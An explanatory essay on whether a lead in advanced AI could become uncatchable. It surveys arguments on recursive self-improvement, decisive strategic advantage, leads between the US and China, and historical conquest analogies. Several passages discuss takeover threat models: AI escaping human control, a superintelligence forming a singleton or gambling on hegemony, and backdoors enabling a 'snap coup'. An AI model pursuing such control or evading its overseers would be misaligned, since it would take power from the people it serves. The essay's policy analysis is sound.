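# Whether a lead in advanced AI could become uncatchable, and what that means for safety oversight

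## What it would mean for an AI lead to be uncatchable

An uncatchable lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is one that no rival could close. Some researchers, company leaders and government officials expect whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI to gain such a lead, either because the AI would speed up its own improvement or because it would let its owner hold everyone else back. Others think any lead would shrink and disappear, as leads in technology usually have. The disagreement matters for safety oversight because testing a model, securing it or delaying its release takes time, and a developer who believes that even a short lead would become uncatchable has a reason to refuse to take that time.

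### The basic terms

A lead is how far one developer or country is ahead of another in AI capability, commonly measured in months. If one company's best model in December can do what a competitor's best model could do in June, the competitor has a six-month lead. (A model is the program that results from training on large amounts of data.) The frontier is the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not their makers have released them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by what models can do, with no fixed threshold for their size or the computing power behind them, so the boundary moves as the technology improves. A developer that matches what the leader could do last year has therefore not necessarily caught up.

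Effective compute is the computing power available to train and run AI models, with gains from better algorithms counted as if they were extra hardware. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that it grows about tenfold a year. This figure is the product of three yearly growth factors, rounded down from 11.25: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. A developer who follows that curve six months behind the leader has about a third of the leader's effective compute. If growth sped up to a hundredfold a year, the same six months would leave the follower with a tenth. A lead can thus stay the same in months while the gap in effective compute widens. Genewein and colleagues think that continued exponential growth in effective compute could bring anything from linear to exponential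 growth in what frontier models can do.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches capable humans across all or nearly all cognitive work, but writers disagree about the exact threshold. Genewein and colleagues set it at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, while *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires a system to equal the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Different developers could therefore be the first to reach AGI under different definitions. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Genewein and colleagues require such a system to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and to finish at least ten times sooner.

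Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which people use AI to build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. Even a partial loop can have an effect, and Genewein and colleagues think a mild form is plausibly under way already, in which current models produce or select training data for their successors. In the most dramatic version, AI takes over all of the research and progress compounds at a rising rate until shortages of chips, energy or time for experiments slow it down.

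Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes a popular view that open models catch up with closed ones in only a few months. Nobody can recall weights after their release, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists among the main difficulties for policymakers. A rival can also copy some of a closed model's abilities by training its own model on the closed model's outputs, a technique called distillation.

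### Three meanings of "uncatchable"

Calling a lead "uncatchable" can mean that the follower will never reach the leader's level, that it will get there too late to matter, or that the leader will use its head start to stop the follower from ever catching up. People often confuse these claims in arguments, but good evidence for one can provide almost no support for the others.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, once predicted in an investor pitch deck that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites this prediction alongside similar statements from others. The relevant evidence would be measurements of how far behind the followers were at each new generation of models, and whether the distance grew. Even a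 long series of such measurements would not establish that followers could never catch up. Showing that would also require explaining why being ahead makes the leader improve faster than a follower who can copy.

A company can also catch up in capability but arrive too late. Suppose two companies build systems that can design new drugs, and one gets there eight months before the other. By the time the second company's system is just as good, the first has filed patents on the best molecules, and the second has to work around them. Comparing the two systems would show no gap. To judge the effect of the delay, one would have to know how quickly a temporary lead turns into lasting advantages, such as patents, customers or factories, and how easily a latecomer can get around them. An eight-month delay might matter a great deal in drugs and not at all in translation software.

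The usual example of a leader that could have used its lead time to stop the follower is the United States after 1945. For some years it alone had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, while the Soviet Union worked on its own bomb with the help of data from its spies. Several American hawks, including senior officers, urged a preventive war. Govind Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* recounts how President Eisenhower recoiled at the likely death toll, and the Soviet Union caught up.

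In the online reading group discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), participants disagreed about whether the United States could have prevented that. One thought that an early attack on Soviet cities, with more bombs soon to follow, might have won world domination. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and would more likely have overrun the rest of Europe. The answer depends on the length of the American lead, but also on the number of bombs, the state of Soviet air defenses and what American leaders were willing to do. The matching question for AI is whether a superintelligence could take away a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) treats that as a condition for any decisive military advantage.

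A country could stay a year behind forever and lose little if its systems were good enough to defend it. A leader that intends to attack needs its lead to last only long enough to carry out the attack.

### Where the idea comes from

The oldest strand of the idea concerns a gap between machines and people, not between rival developers. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good concluded that such a machine could design a better one, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. For a company or country to become uncatchable this way, it would also have to keep control of its machine, and its rivals would have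 to be unable to start their own explosion soon afterwards. Good did set a condition about control, that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it in check.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction author, added competition to the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to appear between 2005 and 2030, and doubted that governments could prevent it even if they were terrified of it. He argued that advances in automation carry such large economic or military advantages that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favor the dangerous version. Much of the present argument against safety rules already appears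 in the paper. Vinge also observed that ideas that once took decades to spread seemed by then to take about eighteen months, which suggests that a lead might be easier to catch.

Most of the later debate uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage". *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination", and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adopt this definition in their analysis of the AI race. The term describes what the leader is able to do, which Bostrom kept separate from whether the leader would do it. Pimpale argues, however, that an attack no leader would ever order can hardly count as an advantage.

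How likely anyone is to get such an advantage depends heavily on the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to strong superintelligence. If takeoff lasts hours or weeks, the first project through it would be far beyond everyone else. If it lasts months or years, several projects may go through it together, with none far ahead. Pimpale expects a slower takeoff from systems like today's large language models, and so thinks a decisive advantage is less likely. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical cases that gradual progress does not rule one out.

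*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the American research organization RAND, describes an economic counterpart, in which an early lead widens until the follower can do nothing to restore the balance on a timescale that matters. The lead widens because AI capability, its use across the economy and the investment which that use funds reinforce one another. In Sytsma's model this can happen without recursive self-improvement, and the definition does not require the leader to want to dominate anyone.

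### Whose lead over whom

Governments mostly think about leads between countries, in practice the United States and China. In Executive Order 14179, President Trump pledged to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Anthropic's pitch deck was about leads between companies. It is easy to switch from countries to companies, or back, without noticing, and doing so usually makes the argument invalid.

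Companies in one country hire each other's engineers, buy from the same suppliers and answer to the same government. If three American companies trade the lead every few months, none has a lasting lead, yet the United States might stay ahead of China throughout. One company might also pull far ahead of its domestic competitors while a foreign one stays close behind it.

A leading company would also be much smaller than a leading state. Participants in Grace's reading group discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a company that dominated the economy was much more likely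 to have its assets seized by force than to seize other people's. Grace similarly argued that the United States was a large fraction of the world when it had a monopoly on the atomic bomb, and that a small group in the same position would have found domination much harder. AI companies' budgets have grown far beyond a billion dollars since 2014, so they would now need smaller productivity gains, but a company, unlike a leading state, is still subject to a government.

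The dispute between open and closed developers matters in both contests because when a company releases a model's weights, domestic competitors and foreign governments get them on the same day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. Testers can compare only the models they have access to, so this figure would not include a company's lead in an unreleased system.

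### The main positions

Amadori and colleagues use the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that AI research done by AI will make even a small lead impossible to close, and that weapons developed with such AI will let the leader easily neutralize its rivals. People who hold this view tend to want their own side to hurry. Their most direct opponents think leads shrink over time. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes what it calls the "durable lead assumption" behind the case for sacrificing regulation to speed.

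Others, including Katzke and Futerman, accept at least for the sake of argument that the first superintelligence could confer overwhelming power, but still reject racing to build it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also take this position. They warn that racing developers may lose control of what they build and that frightened rivals may start a war to prevent defeat, though they also doubt that winning would bring domination.

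Some of those who fear a race propose pacing, which means jointly slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has called for delaying superintelligence to 2040. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the danger comes from the expectation of a lasting first-mover advantage. They propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient without disrupting American progress.

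These camps differ on values and on how far they trust particular governments, but they also disagree on three questions of fact. The first is whether AI that improves AI would widen the gap between leader and follower or speed up both alike. The second is how fast followers catch up, and whether their methods would still work against a much more advanced leader. The third is how much time safety measures would take relative to the size of the lead. A six-week delay would use up a small part of a one-year lead but most of a two-month one.

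## The case that the first to reach advanced AI could not be caught

Most people who expect an uncatchable lead reason the same way. Once AI takes over AI research, progress depends on how good the best available AI is. Whoever owns that AI improves fastest, so a small head start grows into a large one. The leader then uses its better AI to gain wealth and weapons, and uses those to stop anyone else from getting as far.

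Amadori and colleagues assembled this chain from statements by company leaders and researchers. They do not endorse it, and they call for international agreements to prevent the race it encourages. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued for nearly all of it in 2024 in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* in which he urged the United States to win. Much of the older theory comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In its fifth chapter, Bostrom examines the danger that a single AI project could end up dictating the future.

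### AI takes over AI research

Skilled researchers are scarce and slow to train, which limits how fast a field can move. An AI that could do their job would remove that limit, because its owner could run copies around the clock, as many as the available chips allowed. On the dominance view, the pace of AI progress would eventually depend only on how good the best AI systems were at AI research.

*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, summarizes his simple model of how fast a system's intelligence grows. The rate equals the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by the difficulty of improving it further. At first the developers supply most of the effort. Past what Bostrom called the crossover point, the system supplies most of it, so every gain adds to the effort behind the next one.

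Progress after that depends on how the difficulty of further improvement changes. If effort rises in step with capability and the difficulty stays the same, capability doubles at regular intervals, like money at compound interest. If the difficulty rises as fast as capability, it cancels out the extra effort, and capability grows by the same amount in each period. The doublings come faster and faster, as the word "explosion" suggests, only if effort outgrows capability or the difficulty falls.

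The formula does not determine which of these would happen, and there is little evidence from other technologies. Brundage reports that Katja Grace found surprisingly little sign of a strong relationship between a technology's funding and its later rate of progress. She also asked her reading group why intelligence should explode when money grows only steadily, even though people can invest money to get more of it. One participant answered that improving one's own cognitive architecture would be an entirely new field of investment, and that modern economic growth would look explosive to someone from a premodern society.

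Some object that a shortage of chips would slow all this down. People who hold the dominance view reply that AI would also speed up chip design and production. Kokotajlo and others, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, think research would accelerate somewhat even without more chips, partly because most of the AI researchers they surveyed said so, according to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Those researchers were giving an informed opinion about a situation none of them had been in. Mateusz, who examined the case for racing on behalf of the research group Convergence Analysis, is unsure what conditions a self-improving loop would require, where it would stop, and whether it could start soon enough to matter.

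### Why a small head start would grow

In the historical technology races that Bostrom considered, the leading project was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Such a lead usually matters little, but it would matter a great deal if takeoff lasted only days or weeks. Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter adds that even a rival whose takeoff began before the leader's had finished might be far inferior when the leader reached superintelligence, because progress would be accelerating.

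Bostrom also thought rivals might get little warning. In his view, the gap in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein was probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. An AI could then pass through the whole range of human ability quickly, and rivals who had dismissed the leader's system might soon face one more intelligent than any human.

Suppose a leader's capability starts at 1 and doubles six times, with the doublings taking 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 months. A follower takes the same path, starting 7 months later. Growth is smooth within each doubling, and capability cannot exceed 64.

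| Month | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Leader's multiple of the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 14 | 8 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| 15 | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| 15.5 | 32 | 2.2 | 15 |
| 15.75 | 64 | 2.3 | 28 |
| 19 | 64 | 4 | 16 |
| 21 | 64 | 8 | 8 |
| 22 | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| 22.75 | 64 | 64 | 1 |

The follower stays 7 months behind the leader, so at month 15 it is exactly where the leader was at month 8. But the ratio between their capabilities grows quickly. At month 8 the leader is not yet twice as capable as the follower. At month 15 it is 8 times as capable, and about three weeks later, 28 times. Someone watching the two would conclude that the leader had pulled away for good, but the follower draws level 7 months after the leader hits the ceiling. The catch-up would also look sudden, because the follower makes up the last factor of four in about three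 weeks.

According to the dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues reconstruct it, any gap in capability after research is automated "could only grow over time". In the example, the ratio between the two systems' capabilities does grow, up to the ceiling, but the number of months between them does not.

AI progress may well have a limit. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes, suggested that AI research could one day run into a wall of exponentially growing complexity, which human intelligence may face too. He thought this might explain why whales and elephants, whose brains are bigger than ours, are not superintelligent. The doublings in the example also could not keep accelerating forever, because if each took half as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into the first 16 months.

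Capability doublings could instead settle at a steady pace. If every later doubling took a quarter of a month, a leader with a 7-month lead would end up 28 doublings ahead, or about 268 million times as capable, and would stay that far ahead. The follower would never catch up, but it could still do anything the leader could do 7 months earlier.

That is reassuring if the follower's systems only need to be good enough, but much less so in a direct contest, such as protecting a computer network against the leader's AI, where the ratio between the two sides' abilities matters. So the lead is uncatchable only if progress continues without a ceiling in areas where relative ability decides the outcome, or if the leader does something irreversible during the 7 months.

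The example also leaves out copying, though Bostrom argued that even a project that closely monitored the leader might need months to switch to the leader's approach. One participant in Grace's reading group could not see why, since a government with access to the leader's code could run it. Another replied that the government might not have the computers the code was written for, and might take a while to accept that its own approach would not win.

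Aschenbrenner thought copying was the main way the United States could lose. He expected Western companies' better algorithms to be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger, but wrote that security at American labs was so poor that China could steal them. Anyone who stole the weights of an automated AI researcher could start their own intelligence explosion, and might reach superintelligence first by taking fewer precautions. He also thought China could make adequate chips and build power stations faster than the United States. The American lead he described in 2024 was therefore catchable, and would become uncatchable only if the labs secured their secrets before the intelligence explosion began.

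### From better AI to superior force

A lead in AI capability gives power over a rival only once the leader turns it into something else, such as military technology. Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who would make a century's worth of progress in military technology in less than a decade. His *Situational Awareness* uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate what a technological lead can do.

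Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, which he put at 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, about as many troops and tanks as the coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. It won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, 292 coalition soldiers died against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000.

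The economic version of the claim relies on robots. Once AI has automated physical as well as mental work, factories can build more factories, and Aschenbrenner thought growth rates could plausibly reach tens of percent a year. An economy growing at 30% a year expands almost fourteenfold in a decade, compared with about a third at 3%. The leader could then outproduce everyone, with millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. RAND treats it as an open question whether an early lead would become durable dominance or only a temporary gain.

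Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for this argument, because a country that can destroy its attacker's cities does not need to match the attacker's army. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would probably overcome even this. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage the weapons on the ground, and missile defenses could shoot down whatever was left. If the intelligence explosion was fast, he thought it plausible that a lead of only months would be enough. The first superintelligences might shut down an enemy's military by hacking, before the new factories were built.

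None of these weapons existed when he wrote, and he acknowledged that unknown limits of science and many frictions could slow things down. The Gulf War is good evidence that a few decades' lead in weapons can defeat a large conventional army. But we can learn little from it about how long a leader in AI would need to design, build and deploy such weapons, and Iraq had no nuclear deterrent. Destroying an army also doesn't settle who governs afterwards, as Mateusz points out with the later American war in Iraq.

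### Stopping everyone else

The worked example showed why the leader might have to act before its rivals arrived. Bostrom calls the result a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) lists among a singleton's powers the ability to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy. A country with that ability would have a permanent lead, however fast the follower progressed.

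People who accept the rest of the argument disagree about how the leader would keep rivals from catching up. It could destroy their AI programs or threaten to. Aschenbrenner preferred a bargain in which the United States, once it was clearly going to win, would offer China and others a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept limits on building dangerous AI. He compared this to the nuclear nonproliferation system, in which the United States offered help with civilian nuclear power and backed the rules with its military.

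He thought the bargain would have to come late, because an agreement between near-equals would collapse. During the Cold War, each side had thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating on an arms treaty and building a few more. But if a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a secret crash program could win the race, and each side would have to worry that the other had one.

Aschenbrenner wanted a long lead partly for safety. He thought the leader might need to pause for, say, six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to make sure it could still control its systems. A two-year lead would leave time for that, but a two-month lead would leave no margin, and in that case he expected the leader to race ahead regardless. His argument therefore supports building a lead early and using some of it for caution later, although he also thought American regulation could cause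 unreasonable delays.

The leader might also decline to act. Human governments are cautious about gambles that could destroy them, which is one reason Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage to form a singleton. One of Grace's readers suggested that the United States in the early atomic age would probably have refused an even chance of world hegemony or destruction, but that a machine indifferent to risk might take the bet. Mateusz notes that most people who urge the United States to race do not say what it should do with its advantage after winning.

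### A decisive lead without a sudden jump

These arguments are most plausible if takeoff is fast. Christiano expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects improving together and trading or stealing each other's ideas. In 2019, Kokotajlo accepted this picture for the sake of argument and still gave at least a 30% chance that one AI project, or one AI, would become able to take over the world.

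Kokotajlo started from military history. By 1860, a single iron-hulled steamship could have defeated all the best fleets of 1850 together, and later ships made the steamships obsolete in turn. A squadron of fighter planes facing planes 30 years older would be limited only by its ammunition. He also tried rating countries as if they were chess players, and guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the whole world of 1910. He concluded that a great power with a 30-year lead could have conquered everyone else at several points in the past 300 years. If history ran 10 times faster, a lead of 3 years should be enough, and at 100 times faster, about 4 months.

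Kokotajlo argued that no power got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution because knowledge leaks out of whole economies. England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. An AI company has far fewer secrets to guard and would need to guard them for only a few years. He saw no reason for leaks and spying to speed up as much as research, since people and institutions would still be doing them. The company also might not have to sell its discoveries to survive. DeepMind had never made a profit, and its parent company kept funding it.

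In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies keep their discoveries to themselves while continuing to use everyone else's. The front-runner starts a year ahead, but leaks and sales cut its lead to six months. Kokotajlo equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At the speeds he had assumed, they would equal only 5 to 50 years, so the front-runner would reach his 30-year mark only if progress was at least 60 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution.

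He later found a more serious mistake. In his 2021 *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he said that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a field produces 10 ideas a year, a project with 30 ideas that its rival lacks is three years ahead. When the field speeds up to 100 ideas a year, those 30 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months, and the project would need to hoard 300 to stay three years ahead.

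If every project kept all its ideas secret and built only on its own, the leader's stock of ideas would grow faster than the follower's, but its lead in months would stay fixed, as in the doubling example. Kokotajlo compared the leader and follower to two identical cars that enter a highway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they are still three seconds apart at the top. In practice a leader gets many of its ideas from public research, which he likened to a strong wind that pushes both cars and supplies 90% of the acceleration. The first car still gets slightly further ahead in distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks greatly.

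Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, but he still thought a decisive advantage was possible. He still believed that the lead required would shrink as progress sped up, and that one company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. The correction weakens the case most where many projects share their work, and much less where a leader makes most of the progress itself, in secret.

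The correction does not affect Kokotajlo's separate 2020 argument about how little superiority a conqueror needs. AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* describes three campaigns in which a few Europeans defeated much larger powers. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and brought down an empire of several million people within about two years. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, yet by 1513 he had seized the ports he wanted around the Indian Ocean.

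Better weapons helped all three, but Kokotajlo did not think they were good enough to explain the victories, and some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. He also credited experience and diplomatic cunning. The conquerors allied with local groups that hated their rulers. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and at least 80,000 local warriors. By analogy, an AI takeover might look like a war between human factions in which one side had better advice from the AI.

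Disease greatly complicates these examples. Smallpox swept through Mexico during Cortés's campaign, and the Inca empire was already suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. The researcher Matthew Barnett objected that disease was the main cause of both conquests. He noted that people in most of Africa had immunity to the same diseases, and that Europeans could not conquer those areas until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo at first added that his lesson might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew the qualification after reading three long histories. Disease does not explain Afonso's success, but he wanted ports rather than whole empires.

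These cases concern how a modest advantage can be turned into conquest. They have no bearing on whether a lead in AI would grow, because the Spanish and the Aztecs were not developing the same technology a few months apart. We also cannot infer from them how a similar campaign would fare against a government that had studied them.

### What is argued and what is assumed

People who think the first to reach advanced AI could not be caught give reasons why automated research could accelerate and why acceleration would widen the leader's advantage in capability, but their reasoning does not show that rivals would end up more months or years behind. They support the step from capability to military superiority with analogies and descriptions of weapons that nobody has built. They mostly assume that the leader would be willing and able to stop its rivals in time, and they make several other assumptions.

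One assumption behind this case is that the operators will keep control of a superintelligent system. Amadori and colleagues say this assumption separates the dominance doctrine from the view that AI will probably escape human control and drive us extinct. Many people who expect dominance are not confident that humans will keep control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at between 10% and 25%, and Aschenbrenner saw no particular reason for superintelligences to keep obeying humans unless someone solved the problem of aligning them. If the AI takes control, the lead may still be uncatchable, but the country that built the AI would not benefit from it.

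Another is that "the leader" is a single decision-maker. Grace pointed out that an AI could be more capable than all of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, if the company that made it sold versions to many customers with different goals. A company might well prefer selling the AI to keeping it for itself. She doubted that the inventor of writing should have kept it secret to seize power, even though writing might have seemed a good way to speed up one's own improvement. Control could change hands even within one government. An engineer or a foreign hacker might insert a hidden backdoor into the system, and whoever controlled the backdoor could stage what Amadori and colleagues call a "snap coup".

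Moving from prediction to policy requires further assumptions. Mateusz separates four claims that people who urge the United States to race often treat as one: that an AI able to give a superpower a decisive advantage is possible, that American dominance would be good, that the United States could build such an AI soon enough to make the effort worthwhile, and that trying would be its best option even after rivals reacted. People usually debate the last claim and leave the others in the background. But a country could lose badly by racing toward an AI that was possible in principle and that it could not build in time. It would have provoked its rivals, and perhaps armed both sides, without gaining the advantage meant to justify the risk.

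## The case that leads in AI wear away

People who expect leads in AI to disappear can still accept that AI will become enormously powerful. They make two independent claims, that followers tend to close gaps and that a leader who stayed ahead could dominate its rivals only if the gap were very large.

### Why followers catch up

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri disputes the "durable lead assumption", the premise that a country can turn a temporary burst of unregulated speed into a lasting gap that rivals cannot quickly erase or leapfrog. He finds three reasons people give for believing it: frontier models need data centers that cost billions of dollars, which few rivals can afford; the United States can withhold advanced chips through export controls; and customers who have built one company's model into their software find it expensive to switch.

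*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists patents, secrecy and early access to scarce hardware, data and talent among the advantages of going first. But latecomers can use the leader's research without paying for it, see what customers want, and wait until the rules are clear. Askell and colleagues cite economists who think these benefits often outweigh those of going first, and they acknowledge that AI may have no first-mover advantage at all.

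In AI, latecomers also pay less for the same capability. According to Abiri, training a model to match GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020, the year OpenAI released it, and $450,000 two years later, a fall of about 70% a year. At that rate, a follower spending a tenth as much as the leader would reach the leader's level about two years later, and one spending half as much would need about seven months. Falling costs therefore limit a lead but don't remove it. The lead stays the same length if the leader keeps outspending the follower by the same ratio, and it grows if the ratio grows.

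Some followers seem to match leading models for much less money. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent about $6 million training a model that performed about as well as one of OpenAI's best, when American competitors were spending roughly $100 million. Abiri notes that DeepSeek's total development cost was probably much higher. A company that trains a model cheaply may first have paid for many failed experiments.

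Ideas also move between companies and countries. In 2023, developers openly released almost two-thirds of new foundation models, and a hacker stole details of OpenAI's internal work. People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Trade secret law can stop an engineer from taking confidential designs to a new employer, but not from using general skill and experience. About 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate degrees in China, and some may go back. Wang (2025) recalls in *2025 letter* that the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Caltech professor who then built missile delivery systems for Beijing.

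The leader may also face diminishing returns. If each gain in capability takes more computing power and data than the last, the leader needs more of both than the follower does to make the same gain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this as their skeptical baseline, and add that a follower can train on the leader's outputs. They acknowledge that better algorithms might avoid diminishing returns, and that AI systems that kept finding such algorithms could create substantial leads.

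Some technological leads last. Wang, who is usually impressed by how fast Chinese industry catches up, says China is still substantially behind the West in semiconductors and aviation. Both depend on specialized machines, suppliers and years of factory experience. AI is a mixed case, because model weights and research ideas can be shared as files but chips cannot. Abiri thinks export controls have done little to preserve the American lead, since Chinese companies stockpiled chips, found ways to use cloud computing and learned to train models more efficiently. But the controls could still matter if progress comes to depend more on the number of chips.

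Economic theory doesn't guarantee that leads will shrink either. Askell and colleagues mention a finding that research races without an end point, in which companies compete just to stay ahead, tend to leave the leader with a monopoly. The case for diffusion depends on imitation remaining much cheaper than discovery.

Abiri concludes that AI advantages last months rather than decades, but grants that sacrificing regulation for speed might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits.

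### How large a lead would have to be

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered capability levels. Perhaps no level would give its owner a decisive advantage over a rival just one level below, though people who want to race seem to assume that some level would. A country with level-30 AI might easily defeat one with level-15 AI, yet be unable to dominate a rival at level 29. If that pattern holds at every level, a country could win the race to each one by a few months and never gain a decisive advantage.

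Nobody has shown that capability works this way, and the levels are only an illustration. The best support offered for it is nuclear deterrence. To dominate a nuclear power, a leader would need new weapons or vastly better strategic decisions, and a slightly better model seems unlikely to provide either.

On the other side, Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison and Kokotajlo's all-conquering great power also involve leads of decades, though Cortés and Pizarro won with much less. Both camps could therefore agree that domination usually takes a lead equal to decades of ordinary progress, but they disagree about whether AI could drive that much progress in a few months.

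Rivals who were falling behind would also respond, most obviously by stealing the leader's model, as Aschenbrenner feared. A widely used scale rates AI companies' security from 1 to 5, and a company at level 5 can withstand priority operations by the best-resourced states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that observers generally put AI companies at levels 2 to 3, and that no quick fix would get them to 4 or 5 within a few months. The thief would still need the skill to run and improve the stolen model.

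A rival could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centers, which would probably halt work there almost immediately. The authors don't consider any of this conclusive, since AI might help companies secure their systems and governments might not dare to attack.

Wu Jialin argues in a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), that rivals need only block the leader's ability to dominate, which usually takes less time than matching it. This is plausible for a country that already has nuclear weapons. It is less clear for computer networks, where an attacker may need only one weakness that the defender has missed.

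An intelligence explosion could leave rivals no time for any of these responses. If the leader went from level 15 to level 30 in a few weeks, it might gain an enormous lead before anyone else understood what had happened. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would make humans more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. That is a good reason for a government not to want an intelligence explosion, but it does not show that rivals could keep up.

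### From better models to national power

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in his 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a Chinese lead in AI would let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States needs AI good enough to defend itself, but thinks Amodei skipped the steps between a better model and a military victory. Before a country can use a better drone, it has to obtain minerals, make components, generate electricity, build factories, train engineers and move the drones to where the fighting is. He also thinks Amodei neglects alliances, education and government finances.

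The country with the best models may not have these strengths. China's capacity to generate electricity was a third of America's in 2000 and more than two and a half times America's in 2024, according to Wang. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, estimates, however, that American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%. It suggests that the United States could stay ahead in the most advanced AI services while China led in applying slightly weaker models to machines and factories.

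Even a country with all the necessary industries would need time to put advanced AI to military use. Anthropic has argued that a government could field a new military capability within weeks of a model acquiring it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes this in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies, those with uses throughout the economy, and found that they took a long time to spread. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular new weapons.

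Military bureaucracy can further delay the use of new models. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the American military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for national security work. He cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a Claude model that was 20 months old. A military that far behind its own country's frontier would get little from a six-month national lead. But a frightened government could suspend the certification process.

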